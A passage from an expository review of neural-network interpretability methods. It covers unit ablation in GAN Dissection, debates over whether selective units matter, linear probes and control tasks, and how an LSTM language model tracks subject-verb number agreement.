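In an invented example, trees normally fill 20 per cent of the area, 50 per cent with the units on and 5 per cent with them off, so the effect is (50 − 5)/20 = 2.25. Dividing by the normal share makes common and rare objects comparable.

Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, starting from its overlap score. They then optimised these numbers to increase the causal effect while penalising large values, and kept the 20 units with the highest numbers. As they ablated more of the tree units, more trees disappeared from around the churches, while the buildings remained. Unit A in the toy network has no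 such specific effect for "left half brighter".

Other objects gave mixed results. In generated conference rooms, ablating a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the training pictures almost always contain it. If so, how well 20 units locate a feature depends partly on the training pictures, and an incomplete removal may mean that other units also carry the feature.

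Bau and colleagues obtained their clearest numerical results from units that produce visual flaws. A person picked out 20 such units from 512 in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that most activated each unit. The results were scored by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real photographs. On pictures that strongly activated the flawed units, ablating those units reduced the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random ablation.

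Bau and colleagues activated the same 20 door units at many positions in pictures of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and their size and style suited the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. Since the intervention was identical each time, the later layers must have suppressed its effect in unsuitable places. Activating the door units can add a door, but whether one appears also depends on the rest of the network, so locating these units only partly explains the result.

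*Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to a network that classifies scenes as well as to generators. According to a newsletter article, *what one neuron knows*, the network recognises ski resorts with the help of units for snow, mountains, trees and houses. When the researchers set these units to zero, the network could no longer recognise ski resorts. By changing the units' values in other ways, they could make it classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The units do not represent "ski resort" themselves, but they respond to things found at ski resorts, so the loss makes sense.

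### Whether selective units matter

In these experiments, researchers chose units they expected to matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, instead asked whether selective units matter more than other units in general, and found that they mostly do not. If that is right, finding a sensitive unit does not show that the network depends on it.

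Their measure of selectivity compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues calculated this score for units in three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet collection. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on new examples increased.

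In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, where 1 would mean that more selective units were always more important. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also picks out units that carry a little information about many classes.

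Other results in the paper support this. Networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks that had learned real patterns. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, made networks less dependent on single units and made the units less selective. Morcos and colleagues conclude that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying networks through such units could mislead researchers. They add that they measured selectivity for classes, such as "cat", and not for features, such as "fur", so the result might not apply to feature-detectors.

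Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They ablated single units in two convolutional networks and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, those two losses lower the average by only about 0.1 points. Ablating a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

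More than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in some class when ablated. The largest of 365 changes will usually look big even if the changes are mostly noise, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control. They rotated the layer's axes at random, as in *Network Dissection*, and ablated the new directions one at a time. The largest drops were smaller than for real units, so the damage to particular classes depends partly on the network's own axes.

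The more selective a unit was for a class, the more its ablation tended to reduce accuracy on the class it affected most. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on data from three copies of the network to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was ablated, and tested it on two other copies. Using selectivity alone, it was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes.

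The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirm that selective units matter less for overall accuracy. They and *GAN Dissection* both got specific results because they measured what happened to the feature in question. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, found that interpretable units, whose responses tend to be independent of those of other units in their layer, are not critical to generalisation, but generalisation is again a measure of the network's performance as a whole.

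Redundancy may explain another part of the disagreement. Selectivity compares one unit's responses to different classes, so it cannot show whether other units respond to the same class. If they do, losing one may make little difference. Zhou and colleagues removed the most important units for a class one after another. Removing five lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. Much of what the network needs for a class is therefore located in about 4 per cent of the layer's 256 units.

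Training also affects how concentrated the information is. When Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, the last convolutional layer had far fewer interpretable units and ablating any one of them did much less damage, but accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well even though a feature has a fairly precise location in only one of them.

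### Selective units in recent work

More recent studies often look for selective units with a procedure from brain imaging called a functional localizer. Researchers show a network pictures of faces, places and other categories and pick out the units that respond most strongly to one category. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, used this procedure to find units selective for faces, bodies, places and words. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, found category-selective units in all the trained networks among their 35 models, but not in untrained ones.

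A localizer tests only sensitivity, and Dipani and Ratan Murty show that this may establish little. They compared the models' selective units with the corresponding brain regions of eight people, using 515 pictures. The median correlation for a region's overall responses was 0.71 between people but only 0.56 between models and people. For detailed response patterns, the figures were 0.47 and 0.21. Some differences were systematic. For example, a human brain area that responds to places responds less when the scene contains people, but the models' place units did not show this effect.

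Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed the selective units and found them neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting activity in the matching brain regions. Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite this line of work and Morcos and colleagues as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for a task. But predicting brain activity is a different task from recognising faces, so this ablation result does little to settle the earlier dispute.

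In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures and developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing the units for different categories caused different, selective deficits in recognition. This supports the view that selective units can matter a great deal for recognising the categories they respond to.

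Hu and colleagues accept both sets of findings, because a unit's selectivity and its causal contribution are separate questions. They warn that ablating a unit shows that the network depends on it but not what it computes, and that other components sometimes compensate for the loss. They advise researchers who find a selective unit to treat it as one hypothesis about where a computation happens, and to check whether the same information is also available from the activity of the whole layer.

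## Diagnostic classifiers and why they only say "somewhere"

To find out whether a whole layer carries particular information, researchers train a diagnostic classifier, or probe, on the layer's activation vectors. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that the researcher limits the form of the mapping between activations and features. The features come from outside the system, for example from a grammar book. The mapping can run in either direction, but nearly all probes of artificial networks predict the feature from the activations.

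### Fitting and testing a probe

The simplest probe is linear. If the feature is a number, the probe computes

ŷ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations of the layer's n units, the w's are the probe's weights, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted value. If the feature is a category, such as a word's part of speech, the probe computes one sum of this kind for each category and converts the sums into probabilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write this as softmax(Ah + b), where each row of the table A holds the weights for one category.

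A researcher runs the trained network on labelled examples, records the activation vectors, and chooses the probe's weights so that its predictions come as close as possible to the labels. The network's own weights don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it wasn't fitted to, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples even when the vectors contain no information about the feature.

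The choice of new examples also matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that distinguishes brain responses to cats from responses to dogs. If the test uses new measurements of the same pictures, the decoder may succeed by recognising those particular pictures, and it would probably succeed on signals from the retina too. Only a test on different cats and dogs can show that the responses separate the two categories.

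### The arithmetic experiment

The term "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), which trained recurrent networks to read arithmetic expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and give the answer. The most successful recurrent design was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate memory cell. Its hidden state follows the rule hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ, where the gate zₜ sets the mix of each unit's old activation and its new candidate h̃ₜ. Each network had 15 hidden units and trained on 15,000 expressions containing up to seven numbers.

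Hupkes and colleagues considered two ways in which a network might do this. On the recursive strategy, it works out each bracket separately and then combines the results, so it has to store the 5 until it has finished with the inner brackets. On the cumulative strategy, it keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It then has to keep track of a mode, plus or minus, because a minus sign in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside. Zednik works through the same expression:

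| Number just read | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy | Cumulative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | plus |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | minus |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | plus |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 | minus |
| After the last bracket | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 | |

Both strategies end at −1, so we can't tell from the network's answers which one it follows. But their intermediate values differ. After the 3, for instance, a recursive network should hold −1 and a cumulative one should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues therefore trained one linear probe to predict the recursive values at every step and another to predict the cumulative values.

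They tested the probes for their best GRU on 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, longer than any it had trained on. The correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Some correlation is likely even for a strategy the network does not follow, because the two strategies give the same value at some steps, such as after the 5 in the example. Another probe predicted the mode with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers, and 93 per cent for nine.

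The match was imperfect. The cumulative total jumps only when a number arrives, whereas the probe's predictions changed gradually at every symbol. The probes also did badly on expressions whose brackets nest towards the right. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. This answers a how-question fairly well, although the recursive strategy's low score is weaker evidence than the cumulative strategy's high score, because the network might hold the recursive values in a form that a linear probe misses.

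The scores do not show which of the 15 units hold the running total. Before training any probes, Hupkes and colleagues had plotted the activations of individual units for three expressions. Units 1 and 12 both changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. If these responses are reliable, at least two units respond to the mode. The output layer gives unit 1 a negative weight and unit 12 almost no weight, so unit 12 has little direct influence on the answer. It could still have an indirect influence, because every hidden unit feeds into the next hidden state. Testing that would take an ablation.

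Hupkes and colleagues found it hard to draw firm conclusions from these plots. They developed the probe partly because inspecting single units misses anything that several units carry jointly. They explain that a probe for sentence length will score equally well whether one unit counts the words or many units encode the count together. They present this as an advantage, which it was for their how-question, but it is the main difficulty for a where-question, because a high score doesn't show which units encode the count.

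### Why a good score does not name units

A linear probe reads the whole activation vector, so it can score well whether the feature depends on one unit or on all of them.

The best score a linear probe can reach also stays the same under any invertible linear change of axes. Suppose one network's layer produces the vector h, and a second network's layer produces Mh, where M is a table of numbers whose effect another table, M⁻¹, can undo. Take any probe on the first layer, with weights w. The probe on the second layer with weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw makes exactly the same predictions, because

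((M⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Mh) = w · h

The table M could spread a feature from one unit over a thousand, or gather it from a thousand units into one, without changing the probe's best possible score. The random rotation in *Network Dissection*, which removed 80 per cent of the distinct detectors, is a change of this kind. Real probes can deviate slightly from this rule because many training procedures penalise large weights, and the penalty may depend on the axes.

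Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a similar problem for models that work in the opposite direction, predicting brain responses from a list of features. If such a model succeeds, infinitely many other lists, each a remixing of the first, would have predicted the responses equally well. The model's success therefore doesn't show that the brain region encodes the features on the original list. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the mistake of concluding that it does the "feature fallacy", a term they take from the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen.

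### Two networks with the same score

Two invented networks, each with two units, show what a probe's score leaves out. Both encode two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each either +1 or −1. For example, z₁ might be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and z₂ might be +1 for past tense and −1 for present. In network A, the two units' activations are h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂. In network B, they are h₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and h₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

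| Subject (z₁) | Tense (z₂) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

A probe for the subject's number is 100 per cent accurate in both networks. It needs the weights (1, 0) in A and (0.71, 0.71) in B, because in B (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = z₁. A researcher who knows only the accuracies cannot tell the networks apart.

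Ablation does distinguish A from B. Setting the first unit to zero in A removes all information about the subject's number and leaves tense untouched, so later layers can recover the number with only 50 per cent accuracy but the tense every time. In B, setting h₁ to zero leaves h₂, which is 1.41 when both features are +1, −1.41 when both are −1, and 0 when they differ. The first two values determine both features, but 0 doesn't show which feature is +1 and which is −1. Later layers can therefore recover each feature with at most 75 per cent accuracy.

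If the network uses the subject's number, then the first unit of A satisfies all of Zednik's conditions for a feature-detector, and an engineer could remove that feature alone by removing that unit. Neither unit of B satisfies the conditions, because each responds partly to the subject and partly to the tense, and removing either one damages both features. The location of "plural subject" therefore differs between the two networks, although the probe's score is the same.

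### What the weights add

Hupkes and colleagues suggest examining a probe's weights for further insight. In this example, the weights do reveal the difference, because the two units are independent and free of noise. When units are correlated, however, very different sets of weights can score equally well, so the weights a probe ends up with may mislead us about where a feature is.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate two ways this happens, using voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. The same arithmetic applies to units. Suppose unit 1's activation is the feature plus noise, and unit 2's activation is the same noise alone. The weights (1, −1) cancel the noise and recover the feature exactly. Unit 2's weight is equal in magnitude to unit 1's, even though unit 2 carries no information about the feature by itself.

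Suppose that units 1 and 2 both equal the feature exactly. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then all give identical predictions, and the probe's weights depend on how the researcher fits it. A fitting method that favors using few units may arbitrarily pick one copy and give the other a weight of zero. Anyone who used the weights to locate the feature would then miss a unit that carries it perfectly.

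For these reasons, Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend interpreting a decoder's accuracy but not its weights. To find out where in the brain some information is, they suggest applying the same decoder to one small region after another and comparing the accuracies. The equivalent for an artificial network is to train the same kind of probe on each layer.

### Comparing layers

Comparing layers raises a problem of its own, which Ivanova and colleagues explain with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before, the amount of information about a feature can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it can never rise. For a feature y, an input x and successive layers h₁, h₂ and h₃, where each h now stands for a whole layer's vector,

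I(y; x) ≥ I(y; h₁) ≥ I(y; h₂) ≥ I(y; h₃)

A feature that is decodable from a late layer must also be decodable from every earlier one, because a probe on layer 1 could carry out the computations of layers 2 and 3 itself and then do whatever a successful probe on layer 3 does. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because the retina's signals already contain the identity of an object that only later stages recognise. Ivanova and colleagues add that a feature decodable from an early layer is also decodable from every later one if each input produces a distinct activation vector at every layer. A powerful enough probe will then succeed at every layer, so its success at one layer doesn't distinguish that layer from the others.

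Limiting the probe restores some differences between layers. In the toy network, a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the contrast directly from the two input units, but a linear probe cannot. The pictures with halves of (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) both have a contrast of 0.5. The picture halfway between them, (0.45, 0.45), has a contrast of 0, but any linear probe that gives 0.5 for the first two must also give 0.5 for this one. On the hidden layer, a linear probe can compute the contrast as A + B. A researcher using linear probes would therefore find that contrast first becomes decodable in the hidden layer, where the network computes the two differences that make it up.

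Ivanova and colleagues ask researchers to justify the choice to use only linear probes. One common justification is that a linear probe approximates what the next stage of processing could extract, but most steps between layers in a language model are nonlinear, so a later layer may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. A nonlinear probe, on the other hand, might infer features that the network never uses. Hupkes and colleagues warn of this when they consider probing their network's gates, which would require a nonlinear probe because the network uses the gates only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step.

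The inequality applies only to complete layers. In a transformer, an attention head can copy information about a sentence's subject to the position of its verb. A probe that reads only the vector at the verb may then fail in early layers and succeed in later ones, however powerful it is, because the information was at another position in the early layers. In this case, comparing layers does show the layer by which the information has reached the verb.

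### Features that are decodable and unused

Even when a probe succeeds at one layer and fails at another, the network may not use what the probe finds. In the tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, for example, networks encoded the tense of a verb although their task did not require it. The researchers also ran a simpler test, in which a network judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In one version, they inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance.

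Ravichander and colleagues repeated the test with networks of 10 to 600 hidden units. The smaller networks did the task about as well as the larger ones, but probes detected *c* less accurately in the smaller networks. This suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it. If so, researchers who assume that a network uses any information a probe can decode may be wrong more often with larger networks.

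Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) identify an assumption behind much of this research, which they call the decoder's dictum. The dictum is that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false because decodability is a poor guide to the content of neural representations, though they think researchers can improve on it.

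A large network can hold a lot of information that it doesn't need for its task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that handle both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. One set of pictures consisted of 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten simple objects. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about these scenes with almost perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question did not mention. The main exception was the position of the object in question, which was harder to predict.

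The answer "yes" does not depend on the colour of a cube in the background, but Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model could use that information later, since it may have to support follow-up questions and captions. Their result is also discouraging for locating a representation. If the residual stream contains almost everything about a scene, learning that it contains the cube's colour does little to narrow down where that colour is represented.

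### Control tasks

A powerful probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "cabinet" is a noun. It would then need the activation vector only to identify the word, so it could succeed even if the network did not represent parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang propose control tasks to measure this. For parts of speech, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 that the real task uses. If "cabinet" happens to get the label for a past-tense verb, it keeps that label wherever it appears. The labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

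selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that produces word vectors with two layers of LSTMs, and on an untrained network of similar design. One type of probe was linear, and the other was a small network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Vectors from | Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
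| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, the two probes were almost equally accurate at the real task, but the one with a hidden layer also memorised random labels very well. Its accuracy of 97.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not help with parts of speech.

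Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer is better at representing parts of speech by less than one percentage point of accuracy, but the second layer is better by a larger margin when measured by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe on both the part-of-speech task and the control task. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. Such a small difference in accuracy can mislead someone trying to locate a feature.

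Low selectivity doesn't prove that a feature is absent. According to Barez and colleagues, it leaves researchers unable to tell whether the probe relied on structure relevant to the task. The control task also assumes that success at random labels is due to the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. The method in that paper probes a language model by prompting it. It scored 74.48 per cent on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it would have been the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how complex a mapping the probe needs. Ivanova and colleagues describe this as measuring how easily a feature can be extracted, while ordinary probing tests only whether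 it can be extracted.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new sources of error. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from a language model's written reasoning. Transplanting some of these states into another run recovers the right answer, and a probe has to predict which ones will do so. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tests small networks on artificial tasks, probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, while most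 of the real probes were almost perfect.

Controls like these make it more credible that the information comes from the network, but they do not identify the units that carry it. A linear change of axes leaves the best linear scores on both the real task and the control task unchanged, so the difference between them stays the same. Networks A and B would still be indistinguishable. High selectivity also does not show that the network uses the feature.

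### Zednik's verdict

Zednik bases his assessment of probes on the arithmetic experiment. He thinks they suit networks that spread a representation over many units, because such networks may have no clearly defined feature-detectors. Probes can help answer how-questions by showing what information a network holds at each step. For where-questions, he thinks they are unlikely to show more than that a representation is "realized somewhere within the system as a whole".

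Zednik's verdict is almost literally true of the arithmetic network, because the probe reads all of its single hidden layer. For networks with many layers, the verdict is too pessimistic if places in the architecture, such as layers, count as answers, because comparing linear probes across layers can show where a feature becomes linearly decodable. Within a layer, the verdict still holds for any linear probe that researchers judge by its score alone. This follows from the change-of-axes argument, which Zednik does not use.

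He also considers probes less useful for intervention. Researchers can ablate a feature-detector and observe the effect, but he finds it unclear how a probe's output could help them change a network's behaviour systematically. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had already used probes for this purpose in 2018, in a study of how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

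## Verb agreement in one language model, studied with both methods

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) probed an LSTM that other researchers had trained and made public. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) searched the same trained network for single units that handle agreement. Because both studies used the same network, it can't explain any differences in where they locate agreement.

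### The task and the model

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In "the keys to the cabinet are", the singular noun "cabinet" comes between the plural subject and the verb. Linguists call an intervening noun with the opposite number an attractor, because it leads people into agreement errors. To test a language model, a researcher gives it the words before the verb and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one.

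Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg introduced this test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). An LSTM they trained to predict the verb's number got it wrong in 17 per cent of sentences with four attractors, where agreeing with the nearest noun would always give the wrong answer. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences.

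Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, got much better results from next-word training. Their English network, which both studies use, has two layers of 650 units and was trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. They tested such networks on 41 English sentences and on nine nonsense versions of each, which keep the grammar but replace the content words at random. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The nonsense versions prevent a network from succeeding just by learning which nouns and verbs usually occur together. The five best networks averaged 81.0 per cent on the originals and 74.1 per cent on the nonsense. Always choosing the more common verb form would have scored 65.9 and 42.5 per cent.

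### Probes for every component and every word

With a hidden state, a memory cell and three gates in each layer, this network produces ten activation vectors per word. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the ten, using 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. The probe had to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. They then tested the probes separately on sentences for which the language model had chosen the right verb form and sentences for which it had chosen the wrong one. These are the average accuracies over all words, where guessing would give 0.50:

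| Component | First layer, model right | First layer, model wrong | Second layer, model right | Second layer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The test sets were small, often 100 sentences or fewer, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.90 means little. The gap between the layers is much larger. It is consistent with the data processing inequality because the second layer has its own memory and can keep the subject's number after the first layer has lost it. Comparing layers is therefore more informative here than in a network without memory, and the result narrows the location to the second layer.

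The probes did far worse on sentences that the language model got wrong. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, regard this as evidence that what the probe decodes is connected to what the network does. Most probing studies lack such evidence. It is only a correlation, though, and difficult sentences could cause problems for the probe and the model independently.

Averaging accuracy over all words hides how it changes within the sentence. The probes were most accurate at or just after the subject and the verb and less accurate in between, yet a network that gets the verb right must have kept the subject's number somewhere. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the code for number changed along the way. They tested this with a technique from neuroscience, the temporal generalisation matrix. They trained a separate probe for each word position and tested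 every probe at every position, which gives a square table of accuracies. If a plural subject raises the activation of one unit at the subject and of a different unit two words later, a probe trained at the subject will fail two words later, while a probe trained at that later position will succeed. Together, these results show that the information is still there in a different code.

Giulianelli and colleagues applied this to the second layer's memory cell, with the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. In sentences that the model got right, probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly elsewhere. Probes trained at positions 1 to 5 worked about equally well across those positions, with a slight dip at the attractor. They conclude that the network has at least two codes for number, a short-lived one around the subject and a more stable one that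 lasts until the verb. The probe trained at position 4, just after the attractor, worked best across the sentence. At that position they also tested each component's probe on the other components, and found that the second layer's hidden state and memory cell had similar codes. This is expected, because the network computes each entry of the hidden state from the matching entry of the cell.

In sentences that the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the first two positions, before any attractor had appeared. At positions 4 and 5 it fell below chance. A probe that does worse than chance is still picking up some information, most likely the number of the attractor, which is always the opposite of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues instead take the result to mean that no information about number was left.

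### Changing the network with a probe

Giulianelli and colleagues then used probes to change the network's behaviour. They stopped the network just after the subject and applied four probes, one each for the hidden state and memory cell of both layers. For each probe they calculated how its error would change with each activation, and shifted the activations a little in the direction that reduced the error. For a logistic probe fitted in the usual way, the shift is

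new h = h + 0.5 (y − p) w

where h is the activation vector, w the probe's weights, p the probability it gives to "plural", and y is 1 if the right answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. If the subject is plural and the probe gives this a probability of only 0.2, the shift is 0.4w. If the probe is already confident and right, almost nothing changes. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

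The intervention raised accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the original sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsense ones. The first gain is only three of 41 sentences, so the second, about 18 of 369, is better evidence. The intervention removed only a third of the errors on the original sentences and a sixth of those on the nonsense ones.

One example sentence begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". Before the change, the network scored the incorrect "suggest" slightly above the correct "suggests", at −5.70 against −5.75. Afterwards, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores for the words in between hardly moved. The effect also lasted, and later in the sentence probes on the gates became more accurate too, although the change did not alter the gates directly.

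This experiment shows one way to use a probe's output to change a system's behaviour systematically, which Zednik doubted could be done. The method is limited in practice because the researchers had to supply the right answer for every sentence. It also answers the where-question only at the level of components. Each shift changed a whole vector of 650 activations in proportion to the probe's weights, so its success shows that the network uses something along the direction of those weights, but not which units matter.

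### Removing 1,300 units one at a time

Lakretz and colleagues set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested verb agreement on sentences built from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Removing a unit consistently brought accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences for only two units, numbers 776 and 988, both in the second layer. A dash in the table means a drop of less than 10 per cent.

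| Example | Subject | Other noun | Full network (%) | Without 776 (%) | Without 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | plural | none | 100 | – | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy greets | singular | none | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | singular | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
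| the boy near the cars greets | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural and unit 988 only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. The effect is as specific as the one on trees in *GAN Dissection*, but it depends on the test sentences. On the naturally occurring sentences that Linzen's group collected, removing 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing 988 had no comparable effect, so a researcher with only those sentences would have missed the singular unit.

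Recordings of the gates show how the two units preserve the subject's number. When the network reads "boys" in "the boys near the car greet", the input gate of unit 776 opens and its memory cell stores the plural. The input gate then closes almost completely and the forget gate stays near 1, so "car" cannot overwrite the stored value. Just before the verb, the output gate releases that value. The unit's connections to the output layer have one sign for singular verb forms and the opposite sign for plural ones, so the stored value makes one set more likely and the other less likely.

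### Number information in the other units

Removing any single unit does little harm in "the boys greet", which suggests that other units also carry number. To check this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all the network's memory cells except 776 and 988. They trained it at the subject and tested it at every later word, in sentences with an attractor. They measured the probability that the probe ranks a random sentence with a plural subject above a random one with a singular subject. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always reverses the order scores 0.

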